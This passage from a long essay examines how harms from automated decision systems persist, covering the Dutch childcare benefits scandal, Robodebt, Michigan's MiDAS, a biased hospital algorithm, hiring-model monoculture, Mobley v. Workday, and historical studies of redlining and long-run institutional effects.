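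Their design assumes that the algorithm stays fixed and that decision-makers don't influence one another, which leaves out the main ways a bias could outlast individual careers. A study of entrenchment would have to compare whole offices with and without the system, include newcomers who never used it, and track any later model trained on the offices' decisions. It would also have to keep testing the offices that never had the system, because if they picked up the same bias elsewhere, the gap between the two groups would close even if no one had lost the bias.

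Researchers could start when an organisation withdraws a model found to be biased, ideally one that only some of its offices had used. A month, a year and five years later, staff in all the offices would assess the same set of invented applications, which would differ only in the applicant's group. This design avoids deliberately giving real lenders or recruiters a biased model for years, which would be unethical.

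## Case histories of harmful systems that were found out

Three of the best-documented harmful systems are the Dutch tax authority's checks on childcare benefits, Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS system for detecting unemployment fraud. Governments stopped using them between 2015 and 2020, long enough ago that some of their lasting effects are now visible. A fourth case is an algorithm that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Only two of the four systems used models that learned from data.

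| System | Software | Period of use | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | Machine-learned risk scores, plus a rigid repayment rule | Risk scores, 2013–2020 | A lawyer, journalists and two members of parliament |
| Robodebt | A simple averaging rule | 2015–2019 | Welfare recipients, legal aid lawyers and a Royal Commission |
| MiDAS | Fixed rules | Automatic fraud findings, 2013–2015 | Claimants, lawyers and journalists |
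| US hospital algorithm | A statistical model trained on past costs | Still in use when exposed in 2019 | Academic researchers |

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and repay any excess later. For years the tax authority applied an all-or-nothing rule. A parent who received €10,000 but could not prove a few hundred euros of their own contribution might have to repay all of it. From 2013, a self-learning model gave applications a risk score, and officials checked those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), not having Dutch nationality raised the score, and the officials never learned why a particular family had scored high.

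The model influenced whom officials investigated, but the repayment rule caused most of the financial damage. Removing the nationality variable would have spread the harm more evenly, but the repayment demands would have been just as large. Families went into debt, and some lost their homes.

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer, began challenging the authority in 2014 on behalf of parents whose payments it had stopped. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017, and journalists and two members of parliament then spent years extracting documents. Meanwhile the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. Parents who appealed therefore lost, which made the authority's position look sound. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned a month later.

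The government promised each recognised victim at least €30,000 and has recognised more than 40,000 parents. By mid-2026 it had finished nearly all the basic assessments, according to its progress letter, 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). Claims for further damages are slower. A foundation called SGH, one of the two main routes for these claims, settles about 300 a month and would need to settle 675 to meet the government's target of finishing by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Those figures imply that roughly 10,000 claims remain, which would take until mid-2029 at the present pace. Parents using SGH wait 180 days before anyone starts on their claim, according to a newspaper report cited by the member of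 parliament Moinat in *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026).

To speed things up, two district courts continued to impose penalties for late decisions even after the Council of State found in June 2026 that the benefits service was stuck, according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede rechtbank gaat door met dwangsommen in toeslagenzaken* (2026). Enneking's *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (2026) reports that the government has also proposed clearer steps and deadlines for municipal support for victims.

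Generous compensation also led to errors. Seven people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). At €30,000 each, their compensation comes to at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians reportedly ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for real victims. The ministry won't ask for the money back.

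A court in The Hague also held the state liable for damage suffered by the children of one affected parent, in a judgment published on 25 November 2026, according to questions that van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) put to the government in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*. This is stronger evidence of harm passing between generations than anything in the credit studies, because it concerns a known wrong and identified victims, but it doesn't show how common such harm was. In 2022, Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar ones and found no sign that the scandal had made child protection orders more likely. Most of the children are also too young for anyone to know what they will earn at forty.

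### Robodebt

Robodebt checked for welfare overpayments. It spread each recipient's income from tax records evenly over the fortnights that income covered and compared the result with what the recipient had reported at the time.

Suppose someone earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and received benefits for the other half. They earned A$13,000 over the year, an average of A$500 a fortnight. The system would count that A$500 as undeclared income in every fortnight they received benefits. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the false debt is A$175 a fortnight, or A$2,275 in all. The calculation works only for people with steady earnings, which many welfare recipients don't have.

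Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2) [2021] FCA 634* (2021). Some people told the court that a relative had killed themselves after receiving a demand for payment.

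The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, and in 2017 members of an administrative tribunal began rejecting debts based on averaging. The government did not appeal, and because the tribunal's decisions at that level were unpublished, other recipients could not rely on them. The Senate inquiry's final report, *Accountability and justice*, points out that the averaging ended only after the courts intervened. Catherine Holmes, who led the later Royal Commission, found four oversight bodies ineffective, including the Ombudsman and the tribunal, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, the country's financial regulator.

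Deception was part of the reason. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) investigated six people and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for cabinet in 2015, and the other misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Neither will be referred for prosecution, because key admissions are inadmissible in a criminal trial, according to NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. The findings came out on 11 March 2026, more than six years after the scheme ended (NACC, *Monthly update March 2026*, 2026).

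The courts also misjudged the case at first. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of A$112 million on top of refunds. The judge thought incompetence was a more likely explanation than conspiracy and considered the victims' negligence claims weak. The settlement covered only interest on the money taken, so about half the victims would have received less than A$100, according to InDaily's *Govt agrees to further $475m robodebt settlement* (2025). The Royal Commission then uncovered documents that the victims' lawyers had never seen. Two victims sought to reopen the case, and the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, more than four times the original settlement.

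The court approved that deal on 23 June 2026. About 125,000 people had registered for a share, and robodebt has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set out proposed fixed payments of A$750 to A$1,750 for people who had repaid false debts. Those who claim more must have their losses assessed individually, with limits of A$20,000 for distress and inconvenience and A$50,000 for personal injury. The law firm running the settlement expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individual claims in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Some victims will therefore have waited about twice as long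 for full compensation as robodebt lasted.

Compensation also depended on luck. In 2021 the judge doubted that anyone would have funded the original case, and thought it unlikely to have gone ahead if a law firm hadn't agreed to be paid only if it won. If the firm had been more cautious, people might still have received refunds, because the government had already conceded a separate test case, but probably little else.

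The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, and the NACC reports that the government has carried out those on budget proposals and on dealing with the Ombudsman. Yet similar problems have appeared elsewhere in the welfare system, in a separate, partly automated programme under which officials cancelled the payments of people who had missed compulsory job-seeking activities. The Ombudsman found that some cancellations were unlawful and in August 2025 recommended compensation. The government resumed cancellations in October 2026 after suspending them for more than two years, despite objections from welfare groups, according to *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) in The Point, which belongs to the Australia Institute, a think tank. Ending Robodebt removed one cause of harm, but the institution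 still tends to automate penalties for people who can seldom afford a lawyer.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS in October 2013. The system compared claimants' reports with employers' records and treated certain discrepancies as possible fraud. Like Robodebt, it could create a discrepancy by averaging earnings, in this case over the weeks of a quarter. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account they had stopped checking. If no answer came within ten days, MiDAS could find the person guilty of fraud without human review. The agency demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the sum, and took money from wages and tax refunds.

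After lawsuits and press reports, the agency stopped making fully automatic fraud findings in 2015. It later rechecked 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%. The number of people falsely accused, including those whose cases had some human involvement, is usually estimated at about 40,000. Such a high false alarm rate could last for almost two years because the agency treated a failure to respond as guilt, so it seldom received the information that would have exposed the mistake.

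The agency had refunded about $21 million by 2017. The state argued that it owed nothing more, but Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that people could sue for damages when the state violated their constitutional right to due process. A $20 million settlement followed that year. Split equally among all 40,000 people, it would come to $500 each, though not everyone could claim.

Refunds are a poor guide to how much harm carries over. A refund returns the money taken, but a victim who missed rent in 2014 may still have had an eviction on record in 2020. To estimate *r*, researchers would need to compare the later incomes and debts of the falsely accused with those of similar claimants whom MiDAS never flagged. Michigan would be a good place to do this because the agency knows who was innocent.

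### The hospital algorithm

The fourth system's harm was much harder to notice because the system took nothing from anyone. Many American hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the software that one large hospital used to choose those patients. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The industry estimated that such tools were applied to about 200 million Americans a year.

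The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used that as a measure of need. But at the same level of illness, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients, partly because Black patients had less access to it. Accurate cost predictions therefore underestimated Black patients' needs. At the score cutoff for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. If the hospital had chosen equally sick patients regardless of race, the Black share of those automatically selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

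Doctors could override the software, but they corrected only a small part of the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which cut their measure of bias by 84%. New York's regulators told the manufacturer's parent company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it.

The repair cost less and took less time than those in the benefits cases, but no known scheme compensated the patients. Few of them could have known they had a claim, because nobody had sent them a refusal. Some of the harm presumably ended when hospitals changed the model, but an illness that went untreated in 2014 could have had permanent effects. The case is one of compounding injustice in Hellman's sense, because the model turned accurate records of unequal care into a reason to give the same patients less care.

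### One screening model, many employers

When one employer removes a bad hiring system, applicants may still face the same judgement elsewhere. In an algorithmic monoculture, many employers screen people with the same model, or with models so similar that they make the same mistakes.

Suppose someone applies to ten employers, each of which rejects 80% of candidates. If the applicant is typical and the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject them is about 11% (0.8^10). If all ten use the same model with the same cutoff, they all make the same decision, so the chance is 80%. If five use the shared model and five decide independently, it is 26%. Each employer still rejects 80% of candidates in all three cases, so auditing any one of them would not reveal the difference.

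Monoculture, in which employers share one hiring algorithm, doesn't by itself reduce the number of jobs. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2024) modelled a large labour market and found that a shared algorithm gives more applicants their first choice of employer, because those it favours receive offers everywhere and can choose among them. But employers as a whole tend to hire weaker candidates, because the mistakes in independent evaluations would have balanced out. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that this can happen even when the shared algorithm is more accurate than each employer's own judgement, in which case no employer would gain by giving it up alone.

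The loss falls on the people the model underrates. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an arbitrary rule at one company may wrong nobody, but the same rule is a serious moral problem when it shuts people out of much of the labour market. They suggest adding some randomness to the decisions. The randomness would also reduce the selective labels problem, as trial loans would for a lender.

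Measurements of deployed systems suggest that shared errors are common. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues examined commercial services for classifying text, images and speech on 11 datasets. They found that every available service got the same item wrong more often than independent errors would explain. When one service improved, it did so mainly on items that a competitor already classified correctly. If hiring software followed the same pattern, improvements would mostly help applicants who already had offers elsewhere.

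Using different suppliers may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

These measurements cover classification and test questions, and employers' actual decisions could be more varied because companies set their own cutoffs, add interviews and recruit through personal contacts. A direct measurement would follow the same applicants across many employers, and usually only the software vendors have the data to do that.

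### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and none hired him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability. The case is an important legal test of screening software shared by employers.

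Workday argued that it only sold software and that its customers made the decisions. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in northern California, let much of the case continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. The ruling matters for monoculture because an applicant could otherwise have to sue each employer separately, without knowing what the other employers had done.

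In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for people aged 40 and over who had applied for jobs through Workday since September 2020 to bring their age discrimination claims together. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period. In July, Lin expanded the group to include applicants assessed with HiredScore, an AI product that Workday had acquired.

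The approval settled who could join the case but not whether the software discriminates, which Workday denies. Courts also dispute whether job applicants can use the age discrimination statute to challenge a neutral practice because of its effects. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that only employees can. A victory for Mobley would give vendors a strong reason to test their products. If Workday wins on the legal question alone, it is possible that nobody will learn how the software treated older applicants.

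### Stronger and weaker corrections

Mobley's case depends on disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral rule can be unlawful if it harms a protected group more than others and the organisation can't justify it. The doctrine is well suited to algorithms because victims don't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. Neither the hospital software nor the student loan model that Earnest used took race as an input.

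The US government has largely stopped using the disparate-impact doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had supported Mobley's legal theory in a brief the year before, but it decided that by the end of September 2025 it would close workers' complaints that rested only on disparate impact. In November the federal consumer finance regulator proposed removing the doctrine from its lending rules. In December the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.

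People can still sue employers over disparate impact because Congress wrote it into the main civil rights statute in 1991, and no president can repeal a statute by order. States can also act, as Massachusetts did against Earnest. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have discriminatory effects. California's rules, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years, which could help someone who learns only later that a tool was unfair.

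Other states have been more hesitant. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, then postponed its requirements from February to June 2026. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 requires proof of intent to discriminate, so a case like Mobley's would fail under it. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

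Even a law that stays in force may achieve little. New York City has required bias audits of some automated hiring tools since 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool falls under the law, so outsiders can't tell which of the other 373 broke it.

The European Union has adopted stricter rules but delayed applying them. Its AI Act treats software for hiring, credit and public benefits as high-risk. Providers of such systems must assess risks, check training data, keep logs and allow for human oversight. Most of these duties were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*,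 2026).

Sixteen months is much shorter than Robodebt's victims have waited, and companies may comply better if technical standards are ready first. But employers and lenders are adopting these systems now, and a practice is harder to change once organisations have built their work around it. Existing law gives Europeans some protection in the meantime. The Dutch data protection authority used privacy law to fine the tax authority €2.75 million over its use of nationality, and the EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

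On balance, algorithmic harms have become harder to correct when the victims don't know about them. A person who receives a false debt notice can still find a lawyer, but someone whom a ranking tool places 400th usually needs an agency with the power to inspect the data, or a rule that makes the company inspect it. The US has withdrawn much of this help from agencies, and the EU has postponed much of the regulation that would make companies inspect their data.

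### Systems that nobody found

The four scandals are a biased sample, because a harmful system becomes a case history only after someone exposes it. Three of the systems sent people demands for money, which gave hundreds of thousands of victims a reason to complain and a document to show a lawyer. Researchers were able to expose the hospital algorithm because they obtained a rare dataset that included both its scores and the patients' health.

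Known cases could greatly underrepresent the harmful systems that are hard to discover. Suppose 50 harmful systems send demands and another 50 quietly rank people. If the chance of discovery is 40% for the first kind and 4% for the second, the public will learn, on average, of 20 systems that send demands and two that rank people. The ranking systems would make up 9% of known cases, although they are half of all cases.

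Looking only at harmful systems that were found out makes correction seem more effective than it is. Known cases end in apologies and refunds partly because someone exposed them, while the victims of undiscovered systems are not repaid. This selection may also exaggerate how long harmful systems last and how much damage they do, because a system that runs for four years has more chances of discovery than one that an agency drops after four months, and reporters prefer large scandals to small ones. Many undiscovered systems probably end for reasons unrelated to the harm, such as an expired contract or a company's purchase of newer software. Police forces, for example, have cancelled predictive policing contracts over cost. The harm to each person may continue after the system ends, without a refund to reduce it.

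The cases are therefore good evidence of how harm happens, though not of how often it does. They show that a crude averaging rule can do as much damage as a trained model, and that officials can keep an unlawful system running for years after the first warnings. To learn how common such systems are, an auditor would have to pick systems in use at random and recheck decisions that nobody had disputed. Michigan got its 93% figure in much this way, by reviewing its automatic fraud findings whether or not the claimant had appealed.

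## Historical studies of how long unequal institutions last

The algorithms in the case histories are too recent for anyone to know how they will affect the grandchildren of the people they harmed. Economists can study unequal rules that governments abolished decades or centuries ago and try to estimate how much of a gap remains after its cause is gone. The closest historical parallel to a modern scoring model is American redlining, the denial of mortgages to people because of the neighbourhood they live in.

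### A grade for every neighbourhood

Many people trace the word "redlining" to maps drawn by the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC), a temporary federal agency that refinanced about a million mortgages during the Great Depression. Between 1935 and 1940, HOLC graded neighbourhoods in more than 200 cities by how risky it thought lending there would be. The maps showed grade A in green, B in blue, C in yellow and D in red.

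The agency's staff consulted local estate agents and lenders and filled in a standard form for each area, covering housing conditions, residents' incomes and the "infiltration" of Black and foreign families. On the form for one red area of Tacoma, Washington, they wrote that it might have been yellow if fewer Black people and poor foreigners had lived there. Hynsjö and Perdoni (2024) report in *Mapping Out Institutional Discrimination* that 85.5% of Black residents in the mapped cities lived in red areas in 1930, compared with 33.3% of White residents. They see the maps as a forerunner of algorithmic decisions because a standard, data-driven tool could lead many separate lenders to avoid the same places.

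### Two sides of the same line

In *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps*, Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder (2021) followed neighbourhoods in 149 cities from 1910 to 2010. They compared quarter-mile strips on either side of the boundaries between the maps' grades. People living that close together have access to much the same jobs, shops and transport, so differences in access can't explain why one side fell behind.

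However, the mapmakers didn't draw their lines at random. The two sides of a typical boundary already differed in 1910 and were drifting apart before the maps existed. To account for this, Aaronson and colleagues laid a grid over each city and gave extra weight to grid lines whose two sides had differed before 1930 about as much as the two sides of a real boundary. These lines showed what would probably have happened without a grade. They also separately analyzed the real boundaries that were least likely according to their statistical model, some of which the agency may have drawn only to close off a shape on the map. The two sides of those boundaries had been nearly identical up to 1930.

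Both methods point to lasting damage. By 1970, the Black share of residents on the red side had risen by 11 percentage points relative to the yellow side, after subtracting the equivalent change across the grid lines. That effect shrank to 2 or 3 points between 1990 and 2010. House values on the red side were about 16% below those on the yellow side in 1930, 27% below in 1980 and 3% below in 2010. Home ownership was 3 to 4 points lower on the red side until 1980 and 1 to 2 points lower after 1990.

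The results were different at the boundaries between yellow and blue areas, where hardly any Black people lived on either side when the agency drew the maps. Yet in 2010 home ownership was still about 7 percentage points lower on the yellow side (3.5 points in the analysis of unlikely boundaries), and house values were 7.5% lower. Aaronson and colleagues aren't sure why. One possibility is that the anti-redlining laws of the 1970s directed credit to poor areas, which were more often red than yellow.

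Congress prohibited racial discrimination in housing in 1968 and passed further laws on fair lending in 1974, 1975 and 1977, so the period after 1970 gives a rough idea of *r*. At the unlikely boundaries between red and yellow areas, the gap in the Black share fell from 9.1 points in 1970 to 1.6 points in 2010. About 18% of the gap remained after 40 years, a carry-over of 65% per decade. The gap in home ownership between yellow and blue areas didn't shrink over the same period. The same policy therefore seems to have produced one gap that mostly faded within 40 years and another that did not. The new laws may have closed some of the first gap, so the 65% may not show how quickly gaps fade by themselves, although Aaronson and colleagues find the timing only suggestive of such an effect.

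They also describe how a shortage of credit could reinforce itself. With fewer buyers able to borrow, prices fall, and owners whose homes are worth less than their mortgages have little reason to repair them. Some Black families who couldn't get a mortgage bought on contract instead, so they had no ownership stake until the final payment and could lose the home and everything they had paid if they missed one. As better-connected residents left, those who remained may have been less able to keep out motorways and large public housing projects. This last step would turn a loss of credit into a loss of power, but the study doesn't test this conjecture.

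The harm also followed people who moved away. Aaronson, Mazumder and colleagues (2022), in *The Long-run Effects of the 1930s Redlining Maps on Children*, linked children in the 1940 census to their tax records in the 1970s and to the 2000 census. Those who lived on the lower-graded side of a boundary got about 0.2 fewer years of schooling, and their adult income was 4.3% lower, averaged across the estimates. Nearly all of them had left their childhood neighbourhood by the 1970s, so its later recovery would have done little for them. Most of these children were White, as most children in American cities were in 1940, and the Black sample was too small to learn much from about whether Black children lost more.

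### Whether the maps did the damage

Some economic historians doubt that the maps caused much of this. Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues (2023), in *The HOLC Maps*, studied nine of the ten largest American cities and argue that the maps mostly recorded existing disadvantage. In 1930, at least five years before the agency drew its first map, house prices were 9% lower just inside the areas later marked red than just across the line in areas later marked yellow.

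Fishback and colleagues also compared neighbourhoods within the red zones. The Black areas were in worse economic condition than the White areas, which were red because they were poor. If the mapmakers had marked Black areas down only because of race, those areas should have been in better condition than the White ones. They conclude that biased line-drawing explains at most 4 to 20% of the concentration of Black households in red zones, since most Black families lived deep inside areas that met the agency's criteria for high risk.

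This does not make the grades fair. Fishback and colleagues attribute the poor condition of Black neighbourhoods to decades of discrimination in work, schooling and housing. In Hellman's terms, a lender who refused credit because of the maps would have compounded that injustice.

A related objection is that the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) was responsible for the discrimination, rather than the HOLC. The FHA insured private mortgages against default, which gave borrowers lower interest rates and longer to repay. *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (Fishback, Rose and colleagues, 2021) examines more than 16,000 loans from Baltimore, Peoria and Greensboro. From the start, the FHA largely avoided the poor central neighbourhoods where most Black residents lived. It did so before the HOLC maps existed, and the pattern of where it insured loans hardly changed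 afterwards. The HOLC had lent to Black homeowners roughly in proportion to their numbers, and had made nine-tenths of its loans before it began mapping neighbourhoods.

In Baltimore, the FHA insured loans to only 25 Black households between 1935 and 1940, while the HOLC had lent to hundreds of Black borrowers, according to the Chicago Fed's *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022). Many of the 25 lived in one upmarket district that barred White residents. The FHA's maps no longer exist for most cities, which helps explain why researchers have concentrated on the HOLC. Amy Hillier, who studied the HOLC's archival records, complains in an article for Penn LDI that dozens of health researchers now use its maps as a measure of structural racism, although the maps were only a proxy for much wider practices.

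The dispute continues. Reaves, Newton and colleagues (2026) argue in *How the Federal Home Loan Bank Board Shared Home Owners Loan Corporation Maps with Private Industry* that officials did distribute the maps to private lenders and knew how lenders would use them. Aaronson and colleagues point out that the FHA insured a few loans in red areas up to 1937 and almost none afterwards, which is about when the agency could first have received copies. But they accept that their estimates may reflect redlining in general, not just these maps.

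The best evidence that the maps themselves mattered comes from the HOLC's rule of mapping only cities with at least 40,000 people. The FHA had no known reason to treat a city of 39,000 differently from one of 41,000. Aaronson and colleagues compared 27 mapped cities just above the cutoff with 26 unmapped cities just below it. From 1930 to 1980, home ownership rose from 48% to 55% in the mapped cities and from 46% to 58% in the unmapped ones, so the mapped cities lost 5 points relative to the others. A similar comparison around an arbitrary cutoff of 25,000 found no such relative decline. The estimate is imprecise because it uses only 53 small cities, and lenders in Chicago or New York may have behaved differently.

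Who is right matters to anyone trying to correct a modern algorithm. If the FHA did most of the damage using its own data, destroying the HOLC maps in 1940 would have changed very little. An auditor who found a biased score today would also have to ask whether removing it would change much.

### A machine-learned comparison

Hynsjö and Perdoni used the same population cutoff differently. They wanted to compare red neighbourhoods in mapped cities with similar neighbourhoods in unmapped ones, but the unmapped cities had no grades. They therefore trained a random forest, an algorithm that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the agency's grades from the 1930 census. They used it to estimate the grades that the agency would probably have given in the unmapped cities. They could then compare red areas in Phoenix, for example, with areas in Raleigh that would probably have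 been red if the agency had mapped the city.

The algorithm graded 91% of test areas correctly. This probably overstates its accuracy in the unmapped cities, because the test areas were small blocks chosen at random from the same cities as the training data, and many had a near neighbour in that data. When the algorithm had no information about a block's surroundings or city, its accuracy fell to 68%.

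By 1940, a red grade had reduced house values by about 8% and raised the Black share of residents by 1.3 percentage points. A yellow grade had reduced house values by about 5%. The effect on house values lasted until the early 1980s, after which Hynsjö and Perdoni couldn't detect it. They found no lasting effect on home ownership or rents across red neighbourhoods as a whole, so their results are more moderate than those of Aaronson and colleagues. However, their estimates differ widely between three overlapping kinds of red neighbourhood.

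| Effect of a red grade by 1940 | Black neighbourhoods | Immigrant neighbourhoods | Low-income neighbourhoods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black share of residents | +4.4 points | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Home ownership | −3.7 points | No clear effect | −2.4 points |
| House values | −12% | No clear effect | No clear effect |

In low-income neighbourhoods, the loss of home ownership barely shrank, from 6.1 percentage points in 1960 to 5.6 in 2010, more than 30 years after the fair lending laws. The average for all red areas does not show this persistence.

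Hynsjö and Perdoni also followed individuals from 1930 to 1940. White residents of red areas in mapped cities were 3.9 percentage points more likely than those in unmapped cities to have moved to an area with a different grade. Black residents were no more likely to have done so. The maps seem to have encouraged people to leave if they had somewhere else to go, while those with the fewest options stayed.

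### Places that recovered

Some red areas have caught up with their neighbours. *When are D-graded neighborhoods not degraded?* (Miñano-Mañero, 2024) found that the remaining gaps between red and yellow areas were about 70–80% smaller where a city had turned an old industrial waterfront into a place to walk. Being near water without such a project made no significant difference.

Trees helped too. To account for the possibility that prosperous areas plant more of them, Miñano-Mañero used outbreaks of tree disease, which forced cities to cut down vulnerable trees and usually to plant several for each one lost. The estimates imply that doubling the tree cover would close the gap. This is encouraging evidence that *r* depends on what governments do, and that fairly ordinary public works can lower it.

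But the study measures convergence by house values, incomes and the share of White residents. All three would rise if richer White families replaced the earlier residents, so a neighbourhood could recover while the people who lost wealth there, and their children, were no better off. To learn what happened to them, researchers would need to follow the former residents, as Aaronson and colleagues did with the children of 1940.

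Redlining also shows that a harm can persist and still be a minor cause of present inequality. Mello and Cho (2026), in *Historical Redlining and Disparities in Neighborhood Violence*, found that gun violence still changes sharply at the old boundaries, but they estimate that redlining accounts for only about 5% of present differences between groups in exposure to violence near their homes. Aaronson and colleagues estimate that the maps explained 40% of the gap in house values between red and yellow neighbourhoods from 1950 to 1980, but no more than 20% of any gap they studied after that.

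### Forced labour, colonies and slavery

Other economists have looked for effects that last for centuries. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010), Melissa Dell studied the forced labour system that Spain imposed on more than 200 Indigenous communities from 1573 to 1812. Each had to send a seventh of its adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Dell compared districts just inside the system's boundary with those just outside, along a stretch where the land and the people had been similar before the system began. Households inside now consume about 25% less than those outside, and their children are more likely to have stunted growth.

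Part of her explanation is that Spain discouraged large estates inside the boundary because they would have competed with the mines for workers. Outside it, big landowners had secure property and enough influence to get roads built, and the roads later connected farmers to markets. The side with less equal landholding therefore ended up richer, which shows that the more unequal place does not always do worse.

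Dell's consumption data come from 2001, which is 189 years (about seven and a half generations) after the system ended. If nothing else has widened the gap since 1812, a gap of 25% after so long implies a very high carry-over. With *r* at 0.9 per generation, households inside would have had to start out 55% poorer. With *r* at 0.8, the figure would be 135%, which is impossible, so on this assumption *r* must have been at least 0.83. The gap may instead have been small in 1812 and grown later, when roads and markets became more valuable. In that case the lack of roads was a continuing cause, and building them would have removed some of the harm.

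*The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), by Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, argues that European colonists built institutions that protected property in places where they could survive, because they expected to live under them. Where disease killed most settlers, it argues, colonial powers set up institutions to extract wealth, and the local elites who took over at independence often kept them. The economists used the death rates of early soldiers, sailors and bishops to predict the quality of institutions in 64 former colonies at the end of the twentieth century, then used the predicted quality to explain income. Local people had much more resistance to the diseases, so the settlers' death rates should affect incomes today only through institutions. By this method, differences in institutions explain most of the income gap between countries such as Nigeria and Chile.

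If that is right, an extractive institution can outlast the people who built it and serve whoever captures it next. This kind of persistence is more worrying than the survival of one ruling group, because replacing the rulers doesn't end the structural imbalance of power.

Nathan Nunn's *The Long-Term Effects of Africa's Slave Trades* (2008) estimated how many people each African country lost to slavery between 1400 and 1900, using shipping records and documents on the ethnic origins of enslaved people. Countries that lost more people for their size are poorer today. Poverty in 1400 is a less likely explanation because the trades took more people from densely populated areas, which were probably more prosperous. In later work with Leonard Wantchekon, Nunn found that members of the ethnic groups that lost the most people to slavery have less trust in their relatives, neighbours and local governments,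 perhaps because captors often turned people against those close to them.

### Neighbours that resemble each other

These studies belong to a large literature with very strong statistical results. Of 25 such papers in leading journals, 14 had results that chance alone would produce less than once in a thousand times if the usual statistical assumptions held, according to slides for *Understanding persistence* (2020). The economist Morgan Kelly thinks these results are implausibly strong.

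Places close to each other tend to be alike. If two towns in the same valley are both poor and both had a colonial mine, they are not two independent pieces of evidence, because whatever made one poor probably affected the other. Large regional patterns are also a problem. Southern Italy differs from northern Italy in hundreds of ways, so almost any old difference between them will be correlated with almost any modern one.

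Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, demonstrate the first problem with 250 imaginary towns scattered over a square. They gave each town a "historical variable" and a "modern outcome", which both varied smoothly across the map but were unrelated to each other. Economists usually judge a result by its *t* statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error, which measures how imprecise the estimate is. A *t* statistic above 2 in either direction should arise by chance about 5% of the time. In the simulations it did so 38% of the time, and 8% of the results were above 4. Because nearby towns had similar values, the 250 towns gave about as much information about an average as 12 unrelated towns would.

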